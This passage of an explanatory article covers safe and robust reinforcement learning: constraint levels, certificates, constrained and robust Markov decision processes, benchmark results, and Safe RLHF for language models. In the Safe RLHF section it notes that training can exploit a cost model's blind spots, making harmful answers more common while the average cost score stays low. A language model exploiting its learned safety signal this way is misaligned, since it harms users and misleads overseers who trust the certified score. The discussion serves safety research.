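# Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning and the Certification of Learned Control Policies

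## Learned controllers, safety constraints and kinds of guarantee

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. It receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more. Engineers use it to produce controllers for legged robots, drones and vehicles, usually by training a neural network in a simulator before running it on a real machine. Training raises the average reward under the training conditions, but it doesn't guarantee that the controller will be safe in a particular situation, such as driving a car on a wet road. Two research communities have worked on this problem. Control theorists start from a model of the machine and derive guarantees for known operating conditions, while reinforcement learning researchers start from data, which lets them handle new tasks more easily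 but usually without guarantees. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) surveys attempts to combine the two approaches and gives them a common vocabulary.

### The decision problem

The standard description of such a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition law P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the system got there. A policy, or controller, is the rule that picks the action: it maps the state to one action, or to probabilities over several. Run the policy once, add up the rewards, and the sum is the return,

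G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and, when it is below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

Control engineers prefer to write the transition law as an equation, next state = f(state, action, noise), and call f the dynamics. Nobody knows the exact f of a real car, so a designer uses a nominal model f̄ in the simulator or the design calculation. Brunke and colleagues write the true dynamics as f = f̄ + f̂, where f̂ is the part the model leaves out.

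A car approaching a wall shows how much can depend on f̂. The car is travelling at 12 m/s, 15 m from the wall. A car with speed v and constant deceleration a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so this one must brake at 12²/(2 × 15) = 4.8 m/s² or more. In the nominal model, the brakes deliver 6 m/s² and the car stops in 12 m, 3 m short of the wall. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the car needs 18 m and hits the wall at about 4.9 m/s.

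In the Markov decision process, the state consists of distance and speed, the action is the brake command, and the transition law advances the state by a fraction of a second. After 0.1 s of full braking, the car has travelled 1.17 m and slowed to 11.4 m/s on the dry road, compared with 1.18 m and 11.6 m/s on the wet one. These differences are small, so the controller gets rather little early warning that its model is wrong.

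A safety constraint is a condition that must hold regardless of the reward. It is usually written as c ≤ 0, where c is a function of state and action. For the car, c can be minus the distance to the wall. The safety constraints Brunke and colleagues list include limits on the state (staying in a lane), limits on the input (the most force a motor can give) and stability, which roughly means that the motion stays near a desired path or converges to it.

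### Always, with a stated probability, or only encouraged

How firmly must c ≤ 0 hold? Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels, and number them so that the strongest has the highest number.

Level III, the hard constraint, requires c ≤ 0 for every constraint at every time step. The car meets it if every possible deceleration is at least 4.8 m/s².

Level II requires c ≤ 0 with probability at least p. If the road is wet on one trip in ten and a wet road always limits deceleration to 4 m/s², a car that brakes fully stops in time with probability 0.9, so it meets Level II for any p up to 0.9. Often a method can guarantee no more than this. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), for example, safety holds only with high probability because the sensors are noisy, disturbances alter the state, and the Gaussian process (a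 statistical model that attaches error bars to its predictions) always leaves some uncertainty about the dynamics.

Level I methods only encourage the controller to satisfy the constraint. A designer can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever c rises above 0, or limit the expected total safety cost over an episode. A penalty can work well if it has the right weight. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to squat without dropping its base below 0.4 m. With the right penalty weight, an ordinary algorithm did about as well as their constrained method. They found that the right weight depended heavily on the task, and saw no clear way to choose it beforehand.

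A Level II guarantee can apply to each time step or to a whole episode, and the difference matters a good deal for long runs. The formula in Brunke and colleagues applies to each step separately, whereas Mestres and colleagues require the state to stay in the permitted set from the first step to the last with probability at least 1 − δ. Their humanoid policy acts 50 times a second in 10-second episodes, which makes 500 decisions per episode. A probability of 0.999 at each step therefore guarantees only 1 − 500 × 0.001 = 0.5 for the episode, or about 0.61 if failures are independent. Without assuming independence, guaranteeing 0.99 for the episode requires 0.99998 at each step. Mestres and colleagues also prove that a tight enough limit on expected cost implies the whole-episode condition, but a policy can meet that condition and still break the limit.

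### Why a good test average does not settle the matter

Suppose a brisk stop before the wall earns 100 points, a gentle stop earns 90, and a crash loses 900. A policy that always stops gently averages 90 points. A policy that stops briskly on 99% of trips and crashes on the other 1% also averages 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 900 = 90 points. The two policies have the same average return, but the second violates the hard constraint, falls short of a required probability of 0.999 of avoiding a crash, and exceeds a limit of, say, 0.005 expected crashes per trip.

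In experiments, controllers with similar performance have differed greatly in how often they violated safety constraints. Brunke and colleagues trained proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, to balance a pole on a moving cart while keeping the cart within position limits. They compared plain PPO with a version that was penalized near the limits and a version whose actions passed through a correcting safety layer. All three reached the same performance after learning, but the two versions that took the limits into account had far fewer violations. On the humanoid's walking task, Mestres and colleagues likewise found plain PPO ended with a reward comparable to their method's, but with substantially more episodes in which the robot broke a limit on height, tilt or balance.

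Counting crashes is better than counting points, but it still can't establish Level III, because a controller that stops safely a thousand times on dry roads may crash on the first wet one. Those stops are some evidence about Level II, but only for roads like those in the test. Falsification, the deliberate search for failures, has the same limit. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from verification because a single counterexample refutes a safety claim, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the controller is safe in untested conditions.

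### What a certificate contains

A certificate is a checkable proof, or a statistical bound, that a policy has some safety property. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper about AI systems in general, builds such guarantees from a model of the world, a specification of what is acceptable, and a verifier that produces the proof or bound relative to that model. For controllers, it helps to split the world model into the system the certificate covers and the assumptions made about it, which gives four parts to look for: system, property, assumptions and confidence.

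For the car, the system might be this car approaching at no more than 12 m/s and applying full brakes 15 m from the wall. The property is that it stops before the wall. The assumptions are that the brakes deliver at least 4.8 m/s² and do so from the instant of the command. Given these assumptions, the confidence is complete because the rest is arithmetic. Stating the guarantee this way makes it easier to see that its weak point is the assumption of instant braking. At 12 m/s, a quarter-second delay in the brake line uses up 3 m, the whole margin of the nominal model, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal this.

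A statistical certificate differs in its last part and involves two probabilities that are easy to confuse. In the claim "with 95% confidence, at least 99% of trips on such roads end short of the wall", the 99% is part of the property, which is a Level II constraint. The 95% accounts for chance in the sampling. If the engineers repeated the whole test programme many times, at most 5% of the repetitions would produce a false claim.

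The main theorem of Mestres and colleagues shows the four parts in a real case. The system is a Markov decision process whose transition law is fixed but unknown. The property is that, over K successive updates of an initially safe policy, the expected value of the constraint function never exceeds its limit by more than a calculable amount. The confidence is 1 − Kδ̄, where δ̄ is the chance of a bad estimate at any one update, so it declines as training goes on. Among the assumptions are small enough update steps, a bound on the bias of the estimates, and a minimum number of rollouts (runs of the policy) per update, which has to be at least

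2dB² ln(4d/δ̄) / ε²

where d is the number of parameters in the policy, B bounds each entry of the estimated gradient and ε is the tolerated sampling error. Put in some illustrative values, a modest network with d = 100,000, together with B = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ̄ = 0.01, and the formula asks for about 350 million rollouts at every update. Mestres and colleagues say openly that their experiments do not meet the requirement on rollouts or the one on step size. Their robots behaved well all the same, better than the theorem would have promised, but the evidence for that good behaviour is then the experiments themselves.

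Brunke and colleagues list as an open problem that guarantees tend to rest on conditions engineers have a hard time checking before the robot runs, such as a known limit on how fast the dynamics can vary or a known bound on disturbances. Manganaris and colleagues see a continuing trade-off between the strength of a guarantee and the complexity of the policies and systems it covers, and they expect researchers to accept weaker guarantees in order to cover modern robot policies. That may well be the right choice, but it means that two certificates with the same stated guarantee can differ enormously in value, depending on their assumptions.

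### Randomness, unknown dynamics and unknown distributions

Assumptions about a controller's environment depend on what the designer does not know. The easiest case is aleatoric uncertainty, or randomness within known dynamics. For example, a driver who presses the brake pedal the same way twice will slow the car slightly differently each time, because of small effects that nobody can track, but the designer knows the probabilities. The transition law of a Markov decision process already accounts for this randomness.

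Ignorance of the dynamics is epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car whose mass lies somewhere between 950 and 1,050 kg. The mass is fixed, but without further information there is no good reason to treat one value in the range as more likely than another. A worst-case calculation can still cover the whole range. If the brakes exert 6,000 N, the heaviest car slows at about 5.7 m/s² and stops in 12.6 m, so the car stops before the wall whatever its mass within the range. Planning with robust Markov decision processes uses the same idea. Both kinds of uncertainty can also be present at once, when the outcomes of an action are random and their probabilities are known only to lie within some set.

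The line between randomness and missing knowledge depends partly on the model. A coin flip is usually treated as random, but *Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins* (2021) points out that the uncertainty becomes a lack of knowledge if we imagine a physical model good enough to predict how the coin lands. Similarly, a designer who has only a table of frequencies has to treat road grip as random, unless they can fit a sensor to measure it.

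Ignorance of the distribution is a special case of epistemic uncertainty that should be treated separately because it undermines test results in particular. A designer may understand perfectly how a car behaves on each kind of road, and may have tested it on thousands of roads, without knowing how often each kind will occur in use. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has driven a million test miles safely. This record is evidence of a low failure rate in the same operating domain. But if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, the record no longer represents the traffic the car will face, and more data from the old traffic would not help.

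### Three distances between distributions

Drawing conclusions about a deployment distribution that differs from the test distribution requires a measure of how far apart they are. A bound on this distance defines an ambiguity set, the collection of distributions that a guarantee has to cover. Three measures are common. Suppose test roads give 6 m/s² with probability 0.9 and 4 m/s² with probability 0.1 (distribution P), and deployment roads give the same values with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 (distribution Q).

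Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which here is ½(|0.9 − 0.7| + |0.1 − 0.3|) = 0.2. It equals the largest difference between an event's probability under P and its probability under Q. So a crash probability of 0.1 in the test can rise to at most 0.3 in deployment, which is its value in this example.

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. From Q to P it is

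KL(Q‖P) = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) ≈ 0.154

and in the opposite direction, KL(P‖Q), it is about 0.116, so it is not a distance in the strict sense. It also bounds the total variation distance, which is never more than √(KL/2); the value 0.154 gives a bound of 0.28, somewhat looser than the true 0.2. And KL(Q‖P) becomes infinite as soon as deployment contains anything that had probability zero in the test. One icy road at 2 m/s² is enough, however rare it is.

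Wasserstein distance accounts for how far apart the outcomes are. If each distribution is pictured as a pile of sand spread along the scale of decelerations, the distance is the least work, measured as mass times distance moved, needed to turn one pile into the other. Turning P into Q means moving 0.2 of the mass from 6 to 4 m/s², so the distance is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 m/s².

The choice of distance matters more than this example suggests. If brakes that always deliver 6 m/s² wear slightly and always deliver 5.9, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, and the KL divergence is infinite, because the two distributions share no outcome. The Wasserstein distance is only 0.1, which reflects how little the brakes have changed. But a small Wasserstein distance does not ensure safety by itself. If the brakes slip from 4.85 to 4.75 m/s², the distance is also 0.1, yet the probability of hitting the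 wall rises from 0 to 1. A margin above the critical 4.8 m/s² limits this risk. Brakes that start at 6 m/s² must lose 1.2 to reach the critical value, so a Wasserstein shift of 0.1 can push at most 0.1/1.2, or about 8%, of trips below it.

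## Reinforcement learning with a limit on expected cost

A policy has to be safe under its training conditions before it is worth asking how it copes with a shift away from them. The usual way to build safety into training is a constrained Markov decision process, in which each step has a cost as well as a reward. The cost c(s, a) is zero when nothing goes wrong and positive when something does, for example 1 for a collision. Training then looks for the policy π that solves

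maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the expected return, J_c(π) is the expected total cost of an episode (often discounted, like the return), and d is a limit chosen by the designer. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, call this the most widely adopted formulation in safe reinforcement learning. Brunke and colleagues count it as Level I.

### What the limit permits

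For the car that approaches the wall at 12 m/s, the limit could be d = 0.1 expected collisions per episode. A collision ends the episode, so the expected number of collisions equals the probability of one, and the limit allows a collision in one episode out of ten. The policy of always braking fully, which hits the wall only on the one trip in ten when the road is wet, exactly meets this limit. Tomilin and colleagues state a stricter version, in which the expected cost must stay under d from every starting state. That would rule this policy out if the state includes road grip. In their experiments, however, they also average the cost over test episodes.

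A limit on expected cost allows even more unsafe behavior when costs add up within an episode. Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated tasks, usually comes with a limit of 25. If each unsafe step costs 1, a policy stays within this limit even if it takes 25 unsafe steps in every episode, or 250 in one episode out of ten and none in the others.

Tightening the limit d lowers the bound on the probability of a high-cost episode. If costs are never negative, Markov's inequality implies that the probability of a total cost of x or more is at most d/x. With a cost of 1 per collision, a policy whose true expected cost is at most 0.01 therefore avoids collisions in at least 99% of episodes, which is a Level II guarantee. But training relies on estimates of J_c. A policy that has collisions in 1% of episodes has a 37% chance of completing 100 episodes without one, and a batch without collisions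 contains no direct information about what to avoid.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, object to positive limits when the cost represents a catastrophe. They argue that a positive limit makes sense for battery use or wear, but that no collision with a person is acceptable, so they set d = 0.

### The Lagrangian method

Lagrangian methods turn the constrained problem into an ordinary one by putting a price λ ≥ 0, called the multiplier, on cost:

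L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

The algorithm then repeats three steps.

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimate J and J_c.
2. Hold λ fixed and change the policy's parameters slightly in the direction that raises J − λJ_c.
3. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)), where η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under.

PPO-Lagrangian, a common baseline, uses PPO for the second step.

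Suppose a brisk approach to the wall earns 100 points and ends in a collision 20% of the time, while a gentle approach earns 90 and never does. Collisions now count only as cost. The brisk approach is worth 100 − 0.2λ, so the gentle one scores higher only when λ exceeds 50. If λ starts at 0 and η = 10, it rises by 10 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 1 per update, and the policy uses the brisk approach for about 50 updates. At 100 episodes per update, that makes about 1,000 collisions before the policy changes. It then switches to the gentle approach, the cost drops to 0, λ falls back below 50 and the policy returns to the brisk approach. The best solution is to use each approach half the time, which earns 95 points with exactly 0.1 expected collisions, but the algorithm does this only on average over many updates.

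With a neural network the swings can be larger, because the policy changes gradually. The multiplier λ keeps rising until the policy reaches the cost limit. By then λ is far too high, and the policy stays overcautious until λ comes down again. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes this delay and a second cause of oscillation. The same change in the parameters can alter the cost a lot in one region and hardly at all in another, but the ordinary update does not adjust for this.

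Their algorithm, CSPO, does. Write g = J_c − d for the violation and ‖∇g‖ for how steeply it changes with the parameters. To a first approximation, the shortest step back to the limit has length g/‖∇g‖. A violation of 0.1 calls for a step of 0.05 where the steepness is 2, but a step of 1 where it is 0.1. While the policy is over the limit, CSPO therefore replaces λ in the policy update with

λ + αg/‖∇g‖²

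where α, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of the violation to aim to remove. The extra term vanishes once the policy is back within the limit, and Belouadah and colleagues prove that it leaves the candidate solutions of the original problem unchanged. An older remedy, the PID Lagrangian method, adjusts the multiplier according to the present size and trend of the violation as well as its accumulated total.

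When the limit d is zero, J_c − d can't be negative because the costs never are, so λ can never decrease. Wagner and colleagues point out that the result then depends heavily on λ's starting value. A small value can permit unsafe behaviour, while a large one can make the policy permanently overcautious.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to respect the limit at every update instead of waiting for a multiplier to catch up. In the simplified form given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the parameter change Δθ solves

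maximise uᵀΔθ subject to J_c + bᵀΔθ ≤ d and ½ΔθᵀHΔθ ≤ δ

Here u and b are the estimated gradients of return and cost, J_c is the current policy's cost, and H measures how much a parameter change shifts the policy's action probabilities, in KL divergence. If the current cost is 0.08 and the limit is 0.1, the update may raise the predicted cost by at most 0.02. The last condition keeps the new policy inside a trust region, a neighbourhood of the old policy where the linear predictions of return and cost are reasonably accurate. A line search then shortens the step if the estimates of reward and cost don't support it.

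CPO is based on a bound that relates the difference in expected cost between two policies to the average divergence between them. Brunke and colleagues report that this bound implies each iteration nearly satisfies the constraint. Real updates can still violate it because they use noisy gradient estimates and the linear approximation.

If the policy exceeds the cost limit and no step inside the trust region can bring it back under, CPO ignores the reward and takes the step that reduces cost the most. Wagner and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which this rule fails. The first decision can lead to a state that carries the reward, but one of the two actions available there is unsafe. The best policy enters that state and always takes the safe action. Early in training, the policy sometimes takes the unsafe action, so entering the state raises the expected cost. CPO can therefore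 never make entering more likely than it was at the start, and it ends up with a safe policy that earns little reward. Wagner and colleagues' algorithm, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only a fraction of the largest available cost reduction (three quarters in the main experiments), which leaves room to improve the reward at the same time.

### From a limit on the episode to a rule for each action

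Neither method tells the car whether a particular brake command is acceptable. Lyapunov-based constraints break the episode's limit down into conditions on single steps. Suppose a non-negative function L of the state satisfies

c(s, a) + E[L(s′)] ≤ L(s)

on average over the actions that the policy takes in each state. L(s) acts as an allowance for future cost, and each step has to leave enough of it for the steps that follow. Adding up the inequalities along an episode gives an expected total cost of at most L(s₀), so the policy meets the limit if L(s₀) ≤ d. A policy with an allowance of 0.1 can't always take an action that leads half the time to a state where L is 0.3, since 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

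According to Brunke and colleagues, these methods need a starting policy that already satisfies the constraint. The first versions handled only discrete actions, and a later one extended them to continuous actions. The guarantee still concerns expected cost, and it is exact only if L satisfies the inequality everywhere, which a network fitted to data may not do.

A safety critic is a network that estimates the probability that an action will lead to a failure later in the episode. Brunke and colleagues describe three versions:

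- SQRL trains the critic in simulation from labels that say only whether a state is unsafe, then uses it to reject actions while fine-tuning the policy on a similar task.
- Recovery RL adds a second policy that supplies the action when the critic's estimate is too high.
- Conservative Safety Critic trains the estimate to err on the high side, so that it bounds the failure probability from above.

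Brunke and colleagues place all three at Level I because the test for an action is learned. In the braking example, the car's speed after 0.1 s of full braking differs by only 0.2 m/s between a dry road and a wet one. If the speedometer is too noisy to detect this difference, a well-trained critic will estimate the risk at about 0.1 on both roads, which is correct on average but too low for the wet one. Correcting actions with a model of the dynamics can support stronger guarantees if the model is good enough.

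### Limits on the tail and on every state

A separate constraint on the worst episodes can address the weakness of averages. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. Let the cost be the speed at which the car hits the wall, and suppose 90% of roads are dry, 9% are wet and 1% are icy, with a deceleration of 2 m/s². The impact speeds are 0, 4.9 and 9.2 m/s. The expected cost is only 0.53 m/s, but the CVaR at the 10% level is 5.3 m/s, which is a much better indication of how severe a bad trip is.

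CVaR is still an average, but only over the tail. This car would meet a limit of 5.5 m/s despite its 9.2 m/s impacts on ice, and a rarer event could be much worse without breaking the limit. Lowering α helps but leaves less data to learn from, since 1,000 episodes contain only ten in the worst 1%. Researchers have put CVaR limits into the same Lagrangian scheme, so the delay in the multiplier remains.

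Another reply is to impose a constraint in every state. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy*, use a safety index φ(s) that is at most zero in safe states, and require

φ(s′) < max(φ(s) − κ, 0)

at each step. A safe state must lead to another safe state, and from an unsafe state the index must fall by more than κ or drop below zero. A single multiplier can't enforce this, so a second network supplies a multiplier λ(s) for each state.

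The index φ needs careful design. If it depends only on the distance to the wall, a car 5 m away at 12 m/s counts as safe, although it would need to brake at 14.4 m/s². In such states, no action satisfies the constraint for long, and where no action satisfies it at all, the ideal multiplier is infinite. Ma and colleagues therefore include the speed of approach in the index and tune its parameters along with the policy. On six tasks, their method was the only one to end with zero violations. CPO and the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO (an older trust-region algorithm) did not, even with a cost limit of zero. But the proof assumes deterministic dynamics and shows convergence to a local optimum only in the limit of infinite training. It doesn't bound the violations of a network after finite training, and the constraint doesn't cover states outside the distribution on which the method imposes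 it.

### What benchmarks show after training

Ma and colleagues ran their tests on Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019. It gave the field a common set of tasks in which simulated robots have to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. Safety-Gymnasium (2023) maintained and extended it, and CRAX (2026) runs similar tasks on graphics processors, which raises the peak speed by a factor of 25 to 180.

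Tomilin and colleagues used this speed to compare seven safe algorithms and plain PPO on eight tasks at three difficulty levels. They used ten random seeds and trained for 500 million steps per run. They call a final policy safe if its average cost over 128 episodes is below 25.

| Algorithm | Treatment of cost | Safe results | Highest reward among safe policies (24 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ignores it | 12% | 2 |
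| PPOCost | subtracts it from the reward | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | learned multiplier | 96% | 2 |
| PPO-PID | multiplier under PID control | 79% | 1 |
| PPO-Sauté | adds the remaining budget to the state | 25% | 1 |
| P3O | increases a penalty during violations | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | bounds cost within a trust region | 83% | 6 |
| CRPO | alternates reward and cost steps | 58% | 3 |

PPO-Lagrangian kept cost within the limit most reliably but rarely earned the highest reward. PPOCost, which uses a fixed penalty, did well on the easiest level, where 88% of its results were safe, and badly on the hardest, where only 25% were. This fits the earlier finding that the right penalty weight depends heavily on the task. The 96% for PPO-Lagrangian is a share of task settings, not the share of episodes without violations. When policies learned from camera images, reward fell and the limit became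 harder to meet. On five of the eight tasks, no algorithm learned anything useful from images.

Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with eleven other algorithms on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, again with a cost limit of 25. Over the last 100 training epochs, CSPO's average cost was below the limit on all nine tasks. PPO-Lagrangian's average cost was above the limit on four tasks, reaching 30.5 on one of them, and CPO's reached 33.3 on a task in which a car presses buttons. CSPO did not always get the highest return. On the simulated HalfCheetah robot, FOCOPS got a return of 2,871 at a cost of 20.3, while CSPO got 2,008. Small differences in such comparisons probably mean little, because Belouadah and colleagues used five seeds, and Tomilin and colleagues found that with five seeds on their own tasks, the 95% confidence interval still extended about 22% of the mean on either side. Tomilin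 and colleagues also found that changing one ordinary PPO setting raised the reward of three algorithms on a pushing task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, enough to overtake FOCOPS.

Wagner and colleagues measured the share of episodes without a single violation, which is closer to what a safety engineer would want to know. They tested eleven algorithms on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks with the limit set to zero. On Point Goal, where a simple robot has to reach goals among many hazards, PPO-Lagrangian completed 47% of episodes without a violation. CPO reached 86% but with a negative average reward, while SB-TRPO reached 68% with a positive one. Even with CPO, about one episode in seven included a violation, though the constraint permitted none. They attribute these violations partly to sparse cost signals and noisy gradients, and recommend additional safeguards at run time. Raising the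 limit to 15 made the other algorithms considerably less safe on the easier tasks without much gain in reward.

### Violations during training

These results describe policies at the end of training, which is enough if training takes place in a simulator. Wagner and colleagues assume that it does and do not address safe exploration. If a robot learned on real hardware, the thousand collisions in the braking example would all be real, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a Lagrangian method may violate its constraints while the multiplier is still adapting.

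Belouadah and colleagues measured how long policies stayed over the limit. With a simulated humanoid, CSPO took an average of 2.3 epochs to get back under the limit where the cost changed slowly with the parameters and 6.2 where it changed steeply, because CSPO is designed to take smaller steps where the cost is steep. Their measure of how often violations occur excludes the first 30% of training, when an untrained policy is likely to be at its worst. *SteinGate* (2026), which introduces an algorithm that focuses on the tail of the cost distribution, reports that PPO- and TRPO-Lagrangian stayed above the limit for sustained periods. Versions of PPO that add a safety budget to the state had smaller but frequent violations.

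The cart-pole comparison by Brunke and colleagues is also about training. They tested plain PPO, a penalized version (cost shaping) and a version with a safety layer, using ten seeds and more than nine hours of simulated time for each, and ended an episode at the first violation. The safety layer learns a linear approximation of the constraint and replaces each proposed action with the closest one that satisfies it. It had fewer violations during learning than cost shaping and converged just as fast, but the parameter that sets how early it reacts needed careful tuning. It also considers only the next time step, which worked for the cart. But for a car at 12 m/s with steps of 0.1 s, a layer that checks only the distance to the wall would not change the action until about 1.2 m before impact.

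### Safe RLHF: a cost limit for language models

The Lagrangian scheme is also used to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers with higher predicted scores. In Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues proposed in 2023, people judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The helpfulness judgements are used to train a reward model, and the harmlessness judgements a cost model. The language model learns to maximise expected reward subject to a limit on expected cost, with a multiplier that rises and falls as in the braking example. Dai and colleagues put the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca through three rounds of this training, and human evaluators found its answers more helpful and less harmful.

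*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) keeps the separate reward and cost models and adds a safety test after training. The test checks an upper confidence bound on the expected cost, so that a model doesn't pass merely because of a lucky sample. To illustrate with a simple bound, suppose costs lie between 0 and 1 and average 0.05 over 1,000 independent test prompts. Hoeffding's inequality then puts the true mean below 0.05 + √(ln 20 / 2000) ≈ 0.089 with 95% confidence, so the model passes a limit of 0.1. In experiments on three language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, the method produced safe models with high probability and could improve on earlier methods in both helpfulness and harmlessness.

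A bound of this kind certifies the average score from the cost model, but it doesn't certify that the answers are harmless. If the cost model wrongly gives low scores to one type of harmful answer, reinforcement learning can make that type more common wherever it raises the reward. The average score stays low, and more test prompts only tighten the bound on it. To certify a limit on harm, one would have to know how wrong the cost model can be on the trained model's answers, which may be quite unlike the answers that people judged.

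Averaging can also hide more harm here than in the braking example. In Safe RLHF, the cost model gives harmful answers positive scores and harmless ones negative scores, so Markov's inequality, which requires nonnegative costs, no longer applies. For example, nine answers scored −3 and one scored +20 have an average of −0.7, which meets a limit of zero.

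## Robust Markov decision processes

A policy can meet its cost limit in the simulator and break it on the real machine, because training estimates return and cost under a single transition law. A robust Markov decision process replaces that law with an uncertainty set U of possible laws. The aim is to find the policy with the highest robust return, meaning its expected return under the worst law in the set:

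maximise over π [ minimum over P in U of J(π, P) ]

Two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, introduced this formulation. Researchers often describe the inner minimum as the choice of an imaginary adversary who knows the policy and picks the dynamics under which it performs worst.

In the earlier example of stopping before a wall, a brisk stop earns 100 points, a gentle one 90 and a crash −900. Suppose the brisk approach ends in a crash on 0.5% of trips in the nominal model, but the true rate could be as high as 2%. The brisk approach averages 95 points in the nominal model and 80 in the worst case. The gentle approach never crashes and earns 90 either way. Ordinary reinforcement learning would therefore favor the brisk approach, while the robust objective favors the gentle one.

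### Rectangular uncertainty sets

The adversary chooses a transition law for every state and action. With thousands of states, the calculation stays manageable if these choices don't constrain one another, and researchers call a set with this property rectangular. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) defines two versions. In an (s, a)-rectangular set, the adversary chooses separately for each state-action pair, so U is the product of one set U(s, a) per pair. In an s-rectangular set, the adversary chooses separately for each state, but makes one joint choice covering all the actions available there.

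An example adapted from Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows the difference between (s, a)-rectangular and s-rectangular sets. At a fork in a road, one route leads to a state with a reward of 1 and the other to a state with no reward. Both then lead back to the fork, and the designer doesn't know which route is which. An (s, a)-rectangular set lets the adversary make both routes lead to the state with no reward, so every policy has a robust return of 0. An s-rectangular set can require that exactly one route lead to the reward. The adversary must then choose which one before the policy picks a route, so a policy that picks by flipping a coin gets the reward half the time.

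If the set contains only these two fixed arrangements, a policy with memory does better still, because one trip reveals the good route. With γ = 0.9, Grand-Clément's formulas give it a robust return of 4.29, compared with 2.37 for the best policy that depends only on the current state. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy without memory.

### The robust Bellman update

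Many reinforcement learning algorithms are built on the Bellman update, which computes the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. Let V(s) be the best expected return from state s, and Q(s, a) the best expected return when the first action is a. The ordinary update is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), with V(s) = max over a of Q(s, a)

and repeating it from any initial guess leads to the true values. The robust update takes the worst law in the set for that state and action:

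Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′)

This follows from rectangularity. After the first step, the adversary minimises the value of every next state s′. Its choices in those states don't restrict its choice of p in the current state, so it can make all of these choices independently. Finding the worst return over whole sets of dynamics therefore splits into one small minimisation per state and action. For (s, a)-rectangular sets, this gives a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state.

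The robust update converges as fast as the ordinary one. Suppose two guesses, V and W, differ by at most D in any state. For any fixed p, their averages also differ by at most D. If p* is the worst law for W, then

min Σ pV ≤ Σ p*V ≤ Σ p*W + D = min Σ pW + D

and the same holds with V and W exchanged, so the two minima differ by at most D. Choosing the best action can't widen the gap, and the factor γ shrinks it to γD. Mathematicians call such an update a contraction. With γ = 0.9, 44 updates reduce any initial error to less than 1% of its size.

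As a numerical example of one update, suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 with probability 0.1, so the nominal average is 9. Let U(s, a) contain every distribution within a total variation distance of 0.1 from this one. The adversary moves 0.1 of the probability from the good state to the bad one, and the average falls to 0.8 × 10 = 8. If the action also earns an immediate reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, its value drops from 9.1 to 8.2.

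### Finding the worst law without searching for it

With many possible next states, a direct search for the worst p at every update would be slow. Duality replaces it with a search over a single number. For a total variation radius σ, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that goes back to Iyengar:

max over α of { E[min(V, α)] − σ(α − min V) }

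where E is the average under the nominal model and α lies between the lowest and highest values of V. In the example, the expression equals 0.9α − 0.1α, which is largest at α = 10 and again gives 8.

For a KL set of radius δ, which contains every p with KL(p‖P₀) ≤ δ around the nominal law P₀, the worst-case average is

max over β ≥ 0 of { −β ln E[exp(−V/β)] − βδ }

The exponential gives extra weight to next states with low values. The distribution (0.8, 0.2) has a KL divergence of about 0.044 from (0.9, 0.1). With that radius, the maximum is again 8, reached at β ≈ 12.3.

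The sets differ in whether they allow outcomes that the nominal model rules out. If we add a third state, worth −20, that has zero probability under the nominal model, the total variation adversary moves its 0.1 of probability there, and the average falls to 6. The KL adversary can't put any probability on this state, because the divergence would be infinite, so its worst-case average stays at 8.

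A Wasserstein set also allows outcomes absent from the nominal model, but charges for the distance to them. Its formula is

max over λ ≥ 0 of { E[ min over x of (V(x) + λd(s′, x)) ] − λδ }

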